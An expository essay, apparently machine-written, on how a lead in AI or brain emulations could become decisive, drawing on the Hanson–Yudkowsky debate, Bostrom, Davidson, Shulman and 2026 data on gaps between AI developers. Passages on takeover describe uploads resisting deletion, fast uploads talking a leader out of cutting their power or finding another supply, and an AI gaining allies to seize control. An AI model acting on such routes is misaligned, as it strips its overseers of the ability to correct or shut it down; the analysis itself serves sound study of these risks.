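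Groups could also own shares in each other, one of several arrangements Hanson listed that make rivals mind less if someone else wins. In the example, if each group is entitled to 40% of the other's payoff, a group that hides keeps 60% of 5, or 3, the same as it gets by sharing. Yudkowsky added another arrangement, a binding agreement to share the proceeds. However, somebody has to make the winner pay. Shulman noted that anyone who lent money to a successful upload project would have to trust it to repay them, because the courts could no longer enforce the debt. Shareholders would have the same problem.

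Mutual dependence may limit a leader's advantage more reliably. Yudkowsky conceded that if a group gets most of the research it uses from outside, a 50% advantage "doesn't cascade much." Suppose ten groups each produce one unit of research and share it all, so each has ten. One group then becomes 50% faster. If it keeps its work secret but still uses everyone else's, it has 10.5 units and the others have nine, so it is only 17% ahead. If the others find out and stop sharing with it, it has 1.5 units.

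If a trick made the group ten times as fast, it would produce ten units working alone, as many as it used to get from the partnership, so exclusion would no longer hurt it. If it stayed in and hid its work, it would have 19 units against the others' nine. Dependence therefore protects the partnership from ordinary improvements. But a partnership of ten is too small to deter someone with the tenfold trick Yudkowsky described, though a partnership of a hundred might be large enough.

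Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* uses a rough model of a single human-level AI to make a similar case for trade. The model assumes that 30,000 researchers together improve intelligence at about the pace of Moore's law. One more mind would add almost nothing, so the AI would do much better to work as an accountant and buy new hardware with its salary. But this depends on the AI working at human speed, because three uploads at 10,000 times that speed could put in as many hours as all 30,000 researchers.

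### How far apart AI developers are now

Today's AI companies give some idea of how long a technical lead lasts when many well-funded groups compete. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with the best models that companies keep on their own servers. From January to late May 2026, the best open models were an average of four months behind. A comparison from October 2025 found a lag of three months.

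Epoch AI gave the open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. The scores are uncertain enough that the plausible ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap.

The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gain would take more than six months, not four. Part of the difference may arise because new models raise the score in jumps, but the exact length of a lead still depends on how one measures it.

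Chinese models have trailed American ones by longer. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

The top position changes hands more often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led for roughly a year from March 2023 and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These are leads by models, so the count includes changes in which a company replaced its own best model. The index also can't show how far ahead a company is with a model it hasn't let anyone test.

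This evidence mostly supports Hanson. The reader of his blog was right that companies could keep AI code on their servers, but open models still come close to the leading ones within months, which is less than the year Hanson allowed. However, his opponents' arguments don't depend on a lead of years, and in Yudkowsky's scenario a lead of one day is enough.

The next table shows how far ahead these lags would put a leader if its factories or research output doubled at various rates and the follower grew just as fast.

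| Doubling time | Seven-week lead | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 3 times | 16 times | 128 times |
| 1 week | 128 times | 170,000 times | Over a billion times |

A lag of months is therefore reassuring only if each doubling takes at least about that long. If doubling took a week, even the seven-week lead that today's typical top model has would be enormous.

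The lag might shrink as progress speeds up. If the followers copy mainly by thinking, and AI speeds up their thinking as much as the leader's, they might catch up in days. If they have to wait for chips, power stations or a government's permission, the lag could stay at four months even as progress speeds up, and a four-month lead would then put the leader much further ahead.

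## When a lead becomes control of the world

To rule its rivals, a country whose research or factories put it sixteen times ahead of them must still turn its larger share of the world's output into the ability to defeat them, and then turn victory into lasting rule. A country can fail at either step. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output but can't safely disarm Russia, and an army that wins every battle may be unable to govern the territory it has taken.

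### How big a lead is decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead large enough for world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". He argues that whether a project gets one depends largely on the length of the takeoff, the rise from human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably advance together without any of them getting far enough ahead. A takeoff of intermediate length could lead to either outcome.

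To gauge how far apart rivals usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

| Technology | Leader | Lag before the other superpower |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month |
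| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independent warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 months |

Such lags depend on what counts as having the technology. Bostrom's table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, but a lag of 36 months fits the more advanced design the Soviet Union tested in November 1955. Spies and published information often helped the follower, and a successful test also shows everyone else that the technology is possible.

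Ideas that need no factories can stay secret for years too. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas behind public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in the early 1970s, but academics didn't discover them until 1976 and 1978.

A lead of months can be enough even if the takeoff isn't especially fast. In one of Bostrom's examples, the takeoff lasts a year. Outside researchers do most of the work during a slow phase of nine months, and then the system contributes more to its own improvement than they do and finishes in a fast phase of three. A project with a six-month lead finishes three months before its rival reaches the fast phase. A four-month lead would have much the same effect, because the rival would still be in its slow phase when the leader finished. With a one-month lead, the rival would already be in its fast phase. In every case the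 rival will eventually finish unless the leader stops it, and the leader has only the length of its original lead to do so.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave an opposing view in a guest note for Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling them widely than by keeping them. By his reckoning, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, it would produce only a modest fraction of world output, and a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

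One participant replied that the team wouldn't have to match the whole economy if it could overpower a few armies, or steal things faster than other people made them. Christiano thought it more likely that somebody would confiscate the team's own assets. His argument is strong against a company or a laboratory but much weaker against a great power, because a country with a quarter of the world's output only has to become three times as productive to match everyone else combined.

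Output also doesn't reliably predict who can defeat whom. Participants in the same discussion cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others pointed out that epidemics helped the invaders and that local rebels joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that a machine could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a world war.

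In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo also used historical cases to argue that a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive advantage. He was answering people who expect continuous growth across many projects and expect coalitions to form to balance whoever is ahead. He later wrote that his argument contained a big mistake, so it should count for little, but this doesn't prove the coalition argument right. A coalition needs time to form, and it can only balance a leader if its members know how far ahead the leader is.

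### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom suggests that it may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been able to gain one. It didn't take over the world, and the reasons help us judge whether a later leader would.

One reason was that it had very few bombs. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives lower totals than Scott Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, from a collection of American historical statistics.

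| Year | Bombs, according to the Department of Energy | Bombs, according to Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Even these figures may overstate the arsenal. In early 1947, the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs and had not fully assembled any of them. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. A reader points out in Grace's discussion that losing a few more cities might not have crippled it, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. So for most of the period, the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs but probably could not have defeated the Soviet Union without unacceptable losses.

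Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both supported attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before it could build a bomb. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, von Neumann was confident that Soviet spies had already obtained much of the bomb's design, and he believed war would be inevitable once the Soviet Union had an arsenal.

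The American government tried a peaceful alternative in 1946. Under the Baruch plan, it would have given up its monopoly and put uranium mining and nuclear technology under a United Nations agency. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

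A power with self-replicating factories wouldn't be short of weapons for long. According to Department of Energy figures, the American nuclear stockpile doubled about every seven and a half months as it grew from two weapons to 170. A stock that doubled daily would grow that much in less than a week, once somebody had designed the weapon and the factories had the materials.

Occupation would also need fewer people. After winning a war, the United States would have had to watch every country with uranium and engineers for as long as it wanted to keep its monopoly. A thousand uploads running at 10,000 times human speed could do as much watching as ten million people working around the clock. They would still need cameras and other sensors in the right places and machines that could act on what they saw, and somebody would have to trust the uploads.

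A lack of will is harder to predict. Bostrom lists several reasons governments hold back. A state won't usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of becoming ten times as large, although the gamble breaks even on average. Leaders often don't know what would follow an irreversible step that nobody has taken before. They may also have moral rules they won't break for any gain. Above all, conquest by nuclear war would have killed enormous numbers of people.

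A country might have almost nothing to lose by taking control if it could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, an example Bostrom gives. He also imagines a leader that uses a very effective propaganda campaign to persuade other nations to disarm. In either case, little besides moral reluctance would hold the government back. But today's leader starts from a worse position than the United States did in 1945, because its main rivals already have nuclear weapons and could use them before the button was ready.

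### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might avoid this problem by not attacking anybody. Tom Davidson examines the idea in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay about the period after one country takes the lead in artificial general intelligence. If every economy grew at the same steady rate, each country's share of world output would stay the same. But Davidson argues that growth could speed up as economies expand, because a country could use its output to build more machine workers, which would produce more output.

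His model assumes that each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace, output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

The larger economy grows faster, so its share keeps rising. This is the same runaway pattern as in the n = 2 case for upload speeds. The table shows the equation's results for a leader that starts with 51%, 60% or 70% of world output, while everyone else trades freely and grows as a single economy.

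| Growth of the leader's output | Share if it starts at 51% | Share if it starts at 60% | Share if it starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 52% | 67% | 79% |
| 10 times | 58% | 86% | 93% |
| 100 times | 84% | 98% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 times | 98% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The starting share has to be above half because of trade. If the United States started with 25% of world output and stopped trading, the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson thinks the United States could pass 50% through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Britain started with a much smaller share, since no share above 12.5% can rise eightfold. For the United States, the comparison therefore only works for the ratio of its output to everyone else's, which would rise from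 1:3 to 8:3. But the United States wouldn't have to reach 50% alone, because it and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and a country that cut off trade would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. A leader that had more than half of total output before the break would still have more than half afterwards. It could recover the lost output in 19 months if its economy doubled every year, or 11 days if it doubled every week. It might also use the threat of a break to negotiate trade on terms that kept it ahead. This argument is reasonable if both sides lose the same share of output, but a country that lost one irreplaceable supplier could suffer far more than its rivals.

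The spread of technology is a more serious obstacle, because American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad. Davidson gives the example of AI systems telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States, so most of the first new robots would be built abroad, where they would then build more robots. The American government could forbid the sales, but that would make its own companies poorer. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

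A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected secrets to leak much less once AI systems did all the research, because no employee would know them and a human spy couldn't join a company made entirely of software. The reader thought even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or maybe months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The embargo condition is demanding because a small nation would need to import nearly all of its materials.

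A leader could also run out of room to grow. According to the table, one that starts with 60% has to grow a hundredfold to reach 98%. If it had the land area of the United States and covered all of it with solar panels that turned 10% of an average 200 watts of sunlight per square metre into electricity, it would get about 180 terawatts, roughly 60 times the energy the United States uses now. To make its rivals negligible, it would also have to get more value from each unit of energy, or build on the oceans or in space.

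A leader that stopped growing would also let the others catch up. Davidson notes that space could make the lead permanent, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of the world economy might claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep that share after its rivals had learned everything it knew. It could claim more than 90% if being early is a large advantage in space, but Davidson leaves that open.

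Davidson also considers a single company that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and owns a trillion dollars' worth of machines and buildings. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company's machines and buildings doubled in value every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. At the rate Davidson estimates for the period just after general AI, about one doubling a year, the same growth would take about nine years. He originally thought the company would probably not overtake the rest of the world. He later wrote that its chances were better than he had thought, because AI might improve a great deal before the physical expansion began.

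Davidson deliberately leaves out military action, so his model doesn't show whether outgrowing the rest of the world would mean controlling it. A rival with 1% of world output and a few surviving missiles could still refuse orders. It could also see the growth coming for months or years and try to sabotage it. Economic dominance would give the leader the means and a great deal of time to look for a way around those missiles.

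### Who would rule inside the leading power

The leading power's government would itself be slow compared with its uploads. If a cabinet met once a week, uploads running at 10,000 times human speed would live through 190 years between meetings. If the president took five minutes to decide whether to cut off their electricity, the uploads would have 35 days of their own time to talk him out of it or find another supply. The government could run them more slowly, but it would give up its lead.

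Large projects have usually needed many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them in construction and plant operation. Bostrom traces its chain of control from the scientists through the army and the government to the American voters, who were then about a tenth of the world's adults. A project staffed by uploads could need far fewer people's cooperation, since all of its researchers might be copies of a few people. Davidson likewise worries that a small group could stage a coup with obedient AI systems, which would do the work of the civil servants and soldiers who might otherwise refuse.

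Shulman approached the same problem through Hanson's peaceful economy of uploads, in a November 2008 post called "'Evicting' Brain Emulations". In that economy, competition pushes wages down to the cost of running an upload, and ordinary humans live on their investments. Suppose a company runs a million copies of one programmer, and copies of someone else can now do the same work more cheaply. The owners of the computers will want to replace the million copies with the cheaper ones and delete them, but the million are fast and skilled and have strong reason to resist.

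Humans can keep their wealth only if the uploads are obedient enough to accept deletion. In the passage Hanson quotes, Shulman argued that if such control is feasible, an owner could also use the uploads "to aggressively create a global singleton". He imagined a state that filled its upload population with nationalists or ideologues who watched one another, and that might use them to disarm the world's dictatorships.

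The argument creates a problem for Hanson's scenario, because weak control of uploads threatens the owners, while strong control makes conquest possible. There is some room between the two, since people who obey a court that takes their house may still refuse an order to invade a neighbouring country, and uploads of law-abiding people might behave similarly. An upload might also mind deletion less if recent copies of it survived elsewhere, though that wouldn't help if the owners wanted to delete every copy. Shulman shows that controlled uploads could carry out a conquest, but not that whoever controlled them would attempt it.

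Hanson doubted that copies would stay so united, since even twins fight and ideological movements split into factions. Bostrom describes how a group that seizes power could itself split. In a group of a hundred, sixty people could take over and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the remaining fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to defend the existing rules. Davidson raises the same worry about trading blocs, where 51 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, and 26 of the 51 could then outgrow the other 25.

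A single artificial mind wouldn't have this problem, because its parts need not have separate wishes. Uploads are an intermediate case. Two fresh copies of one person agree about almost everything, but at 10,000 times human speed they experience a day apart as 27 years. The speed that makes uploads useful in a race would therefore make a long conspiracy among them harder to hold together. Their owner could restart them every day from the same saved copy, which would keep them loyal to the original purpose but erase most of what they had learned.

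### Whether expecting a war helps cause one

In "Total Tech Wars", posted on 29 November 2008, Hanson objected to how Yudkowsky and Shulman framed the issue. He argued that any new technology makes some people richer than others, so anyone can describe it as a battle. If people believe that the other side wants total victory and will never compromise, they stop sharing, suppress dissent at home and put everything into winning. He wrote that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. The war needn't involve shooting, because a side can grow quietly and turn its resources into weapons only at the end.

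Hanson accepted that uploads would be the largest disruption he could foresee, and that a big change makes the outcome less certain, which gives hope to whoever is behind and frightens whoever is ahead. But he wanted a reason to treat uploads differently from other large inventions, most of which enrich their owners without causing a war. He also thought governments were bad at choosing which races to enter and overestimated the benefit of being first.

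Yudkowsky preferred the term "winner take all", which does not imply violence. He argued that people's expectations can create a winner-take-all contest only with the technologies he called steep, where sharing keeps competitors close together. With a cliff-like technology, someone can win regardless of what people expect.

An example with invented payoffs illustrates the steep case. Suppose two states each get 4 if both share their research and 2 if both keep it secret. If only one keeps secrets, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A state then does better by sharing only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to share. So if each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will keep secrets, both will choose secrecy, although both would have preferred to share. If a state that kept secrets alone could win 1,000 instead of 3, it would share only if it were almost certain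 that secrecy would be punished, and reassurances would have little effect.

Cold War history gives Hanson some support. In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and they pushed for a crash programme to catch up. According to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a 1961 intelligence estimate found four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones. The Manhattan Project also began largely from fear of a German bomb, but Germany decided in 1942 against an effort on that scale. A feared rival can therefore be an illusion, but it isn't always, since the Soviet Union did build nuclear weapons.

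The language Hanson disliked is now common in discussions of AI. *The free world must prevail*, an essay in Situational Awareness about competition with China, predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and warns that authoritarians could use it for world conquest. Governments that read such essays may well race harder. But if a lead in AI really would be decisive, keeping quiet wouldn't remove the advantage of winning and could leave everyone without a plan.

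Yudkowsky replied the next day in "Singletons Rule OK". He asked Hanson what he would do if he came to believe in a winner-take-all technology. Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight for himself or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky thought it strange to stop there, because Hanson could also look for ways to avoid the war. Yudkowsky suggested binding agreements, with each side inspecting the other's source code.

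Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as an attack. To Hanson, a project that announces that its AI will take over the world has more or less declared war on everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that he was writing a program, shopped at supermarkets and hadn't stabbed anybody. Hanson said that a person stepping on an ant might not think of it as a war, but he would be in trouble if he announced his intention and the ant could fight back. This is probably the most practical point in the exchange, because rivals will respond to the project's claim even if it can't do what it says.

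Miller thought Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different times. Hanson was describing the years after the first uploads, when no group would be dominant, and Yudkowsky was describing the period around an intelligence explosion, which might come much later.

### Whether a singleton would be welcome

Hanson was less opposed to a singleton than Yudkowsky had assumed. He agreed that people might well want one if they could choose which kind, but he worried about the war it might take to create one.

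Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton much more frightening. If many powers can destroy one another, they have to spend huge amounts on defence, and they may ruin the resources of space by racing to seize them. He also wanted some things prevented everywhere. Somebody with enough computing power could torture enormous numbers of simulated minds in private, and only a rule that applied everywhere could prevent it. He suggested that if no machine took over, uploads should set up a constitution that a majority vote could change, so the rule wouldn't require a dictator.

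Bostrom gives similar reasons in favour of a singleton. Besides preventing arms races, it could stop a race to colonise space. For this point he relies on a model by Hanson himself, which predicts that independent colonists would use up the resources they were competing for. A singleton could also stop evolution among competing populations from producing creatures whose lives nobody would want. If people formed it before anyone had a decisive lead, it could share the benefits more equally than a conqueror would.

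His main objection to a singleton is still the danger that it would be a bad one. A government that controls everything might also be wasteful, and trying to create one by force, or to prevent one, could cause very large losses. A good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it, but people would be least likely to have that safeguard under a bad singleton, when they would need it most.

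An agreement would be the easiest way to create a single dominant power, and states have the best reason to agree while they don't know who will win. If ten equal powers each have one chance in ten of winning everything, a guaranteed tenth is worth the same on average and carries none of the risk. An agreement becomes less attractive to a power that thinks it is ahead. Bostrom notes that a catastrophe could also build support for one, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

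Mistrust has led countries to reject generous offers before. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. According to Bostrom, Mikhail Gorbachev refused to believe him because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. Even allies have kept secrets from each other. During the Second World War, the United States concealed its bomb project from the Soviet Union, and Britain concealed its success in breaking the German Enigma code. Countries have built large things together, such as the International Space Station, but mostly to share the cost, and none of them could have used the result to conquer the others.

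### What would make it permanent

Empires have ended because their rulers died, their officials rebelled or their neighbours grew stronger. A singleton has no neighbours, and a ruler who was an upload wouldn't have to age. Bostrom therefore suggests that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

A ruling AI could keep control without getting rid of every independent mind. One participant in Grace's discussion argued that a small AI could always survive somewhere or leave at nearly the speed of light. Another answered that the ruling AI only needs to limit how much power the others can get, for example by owning the computers they run on.

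Self-copying factories would make such a limit hard to enforce. Suppose a singleton has a billion of them and has stopped building more. A rebel with one hidden factory that doubled daily would have as many after 30 days, so the singleton would have to find and destroy every such rebel's factories within a few weeks. Even if the chance of a successful revolt is only 0.1% a year, the singleton has just a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. If most of its people are uploads running at 10,000 times human speed and the risk depends on the time they experience, those thousand years pass in about five weeks of calendar time.

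A singleton could try to lower the risk by changing its subjects' minds so that they never wanted to rebel. This might be easier with uploads than with people, because an upload's owner can test each change on a copy. But if the singleton chose the wrong values, that mistake would also be permanent, because nobody would be left who could object.

Distance would be another difficulty. Sending a question to a colony around the nearest star and getting an answer would take more than eight years. Minds running at 10,000 times human speed would experience that wait as about 85,000 years. A singleton run by such minds couldn't supervise its colonists, so it would have to ensure their loyalty before they left.
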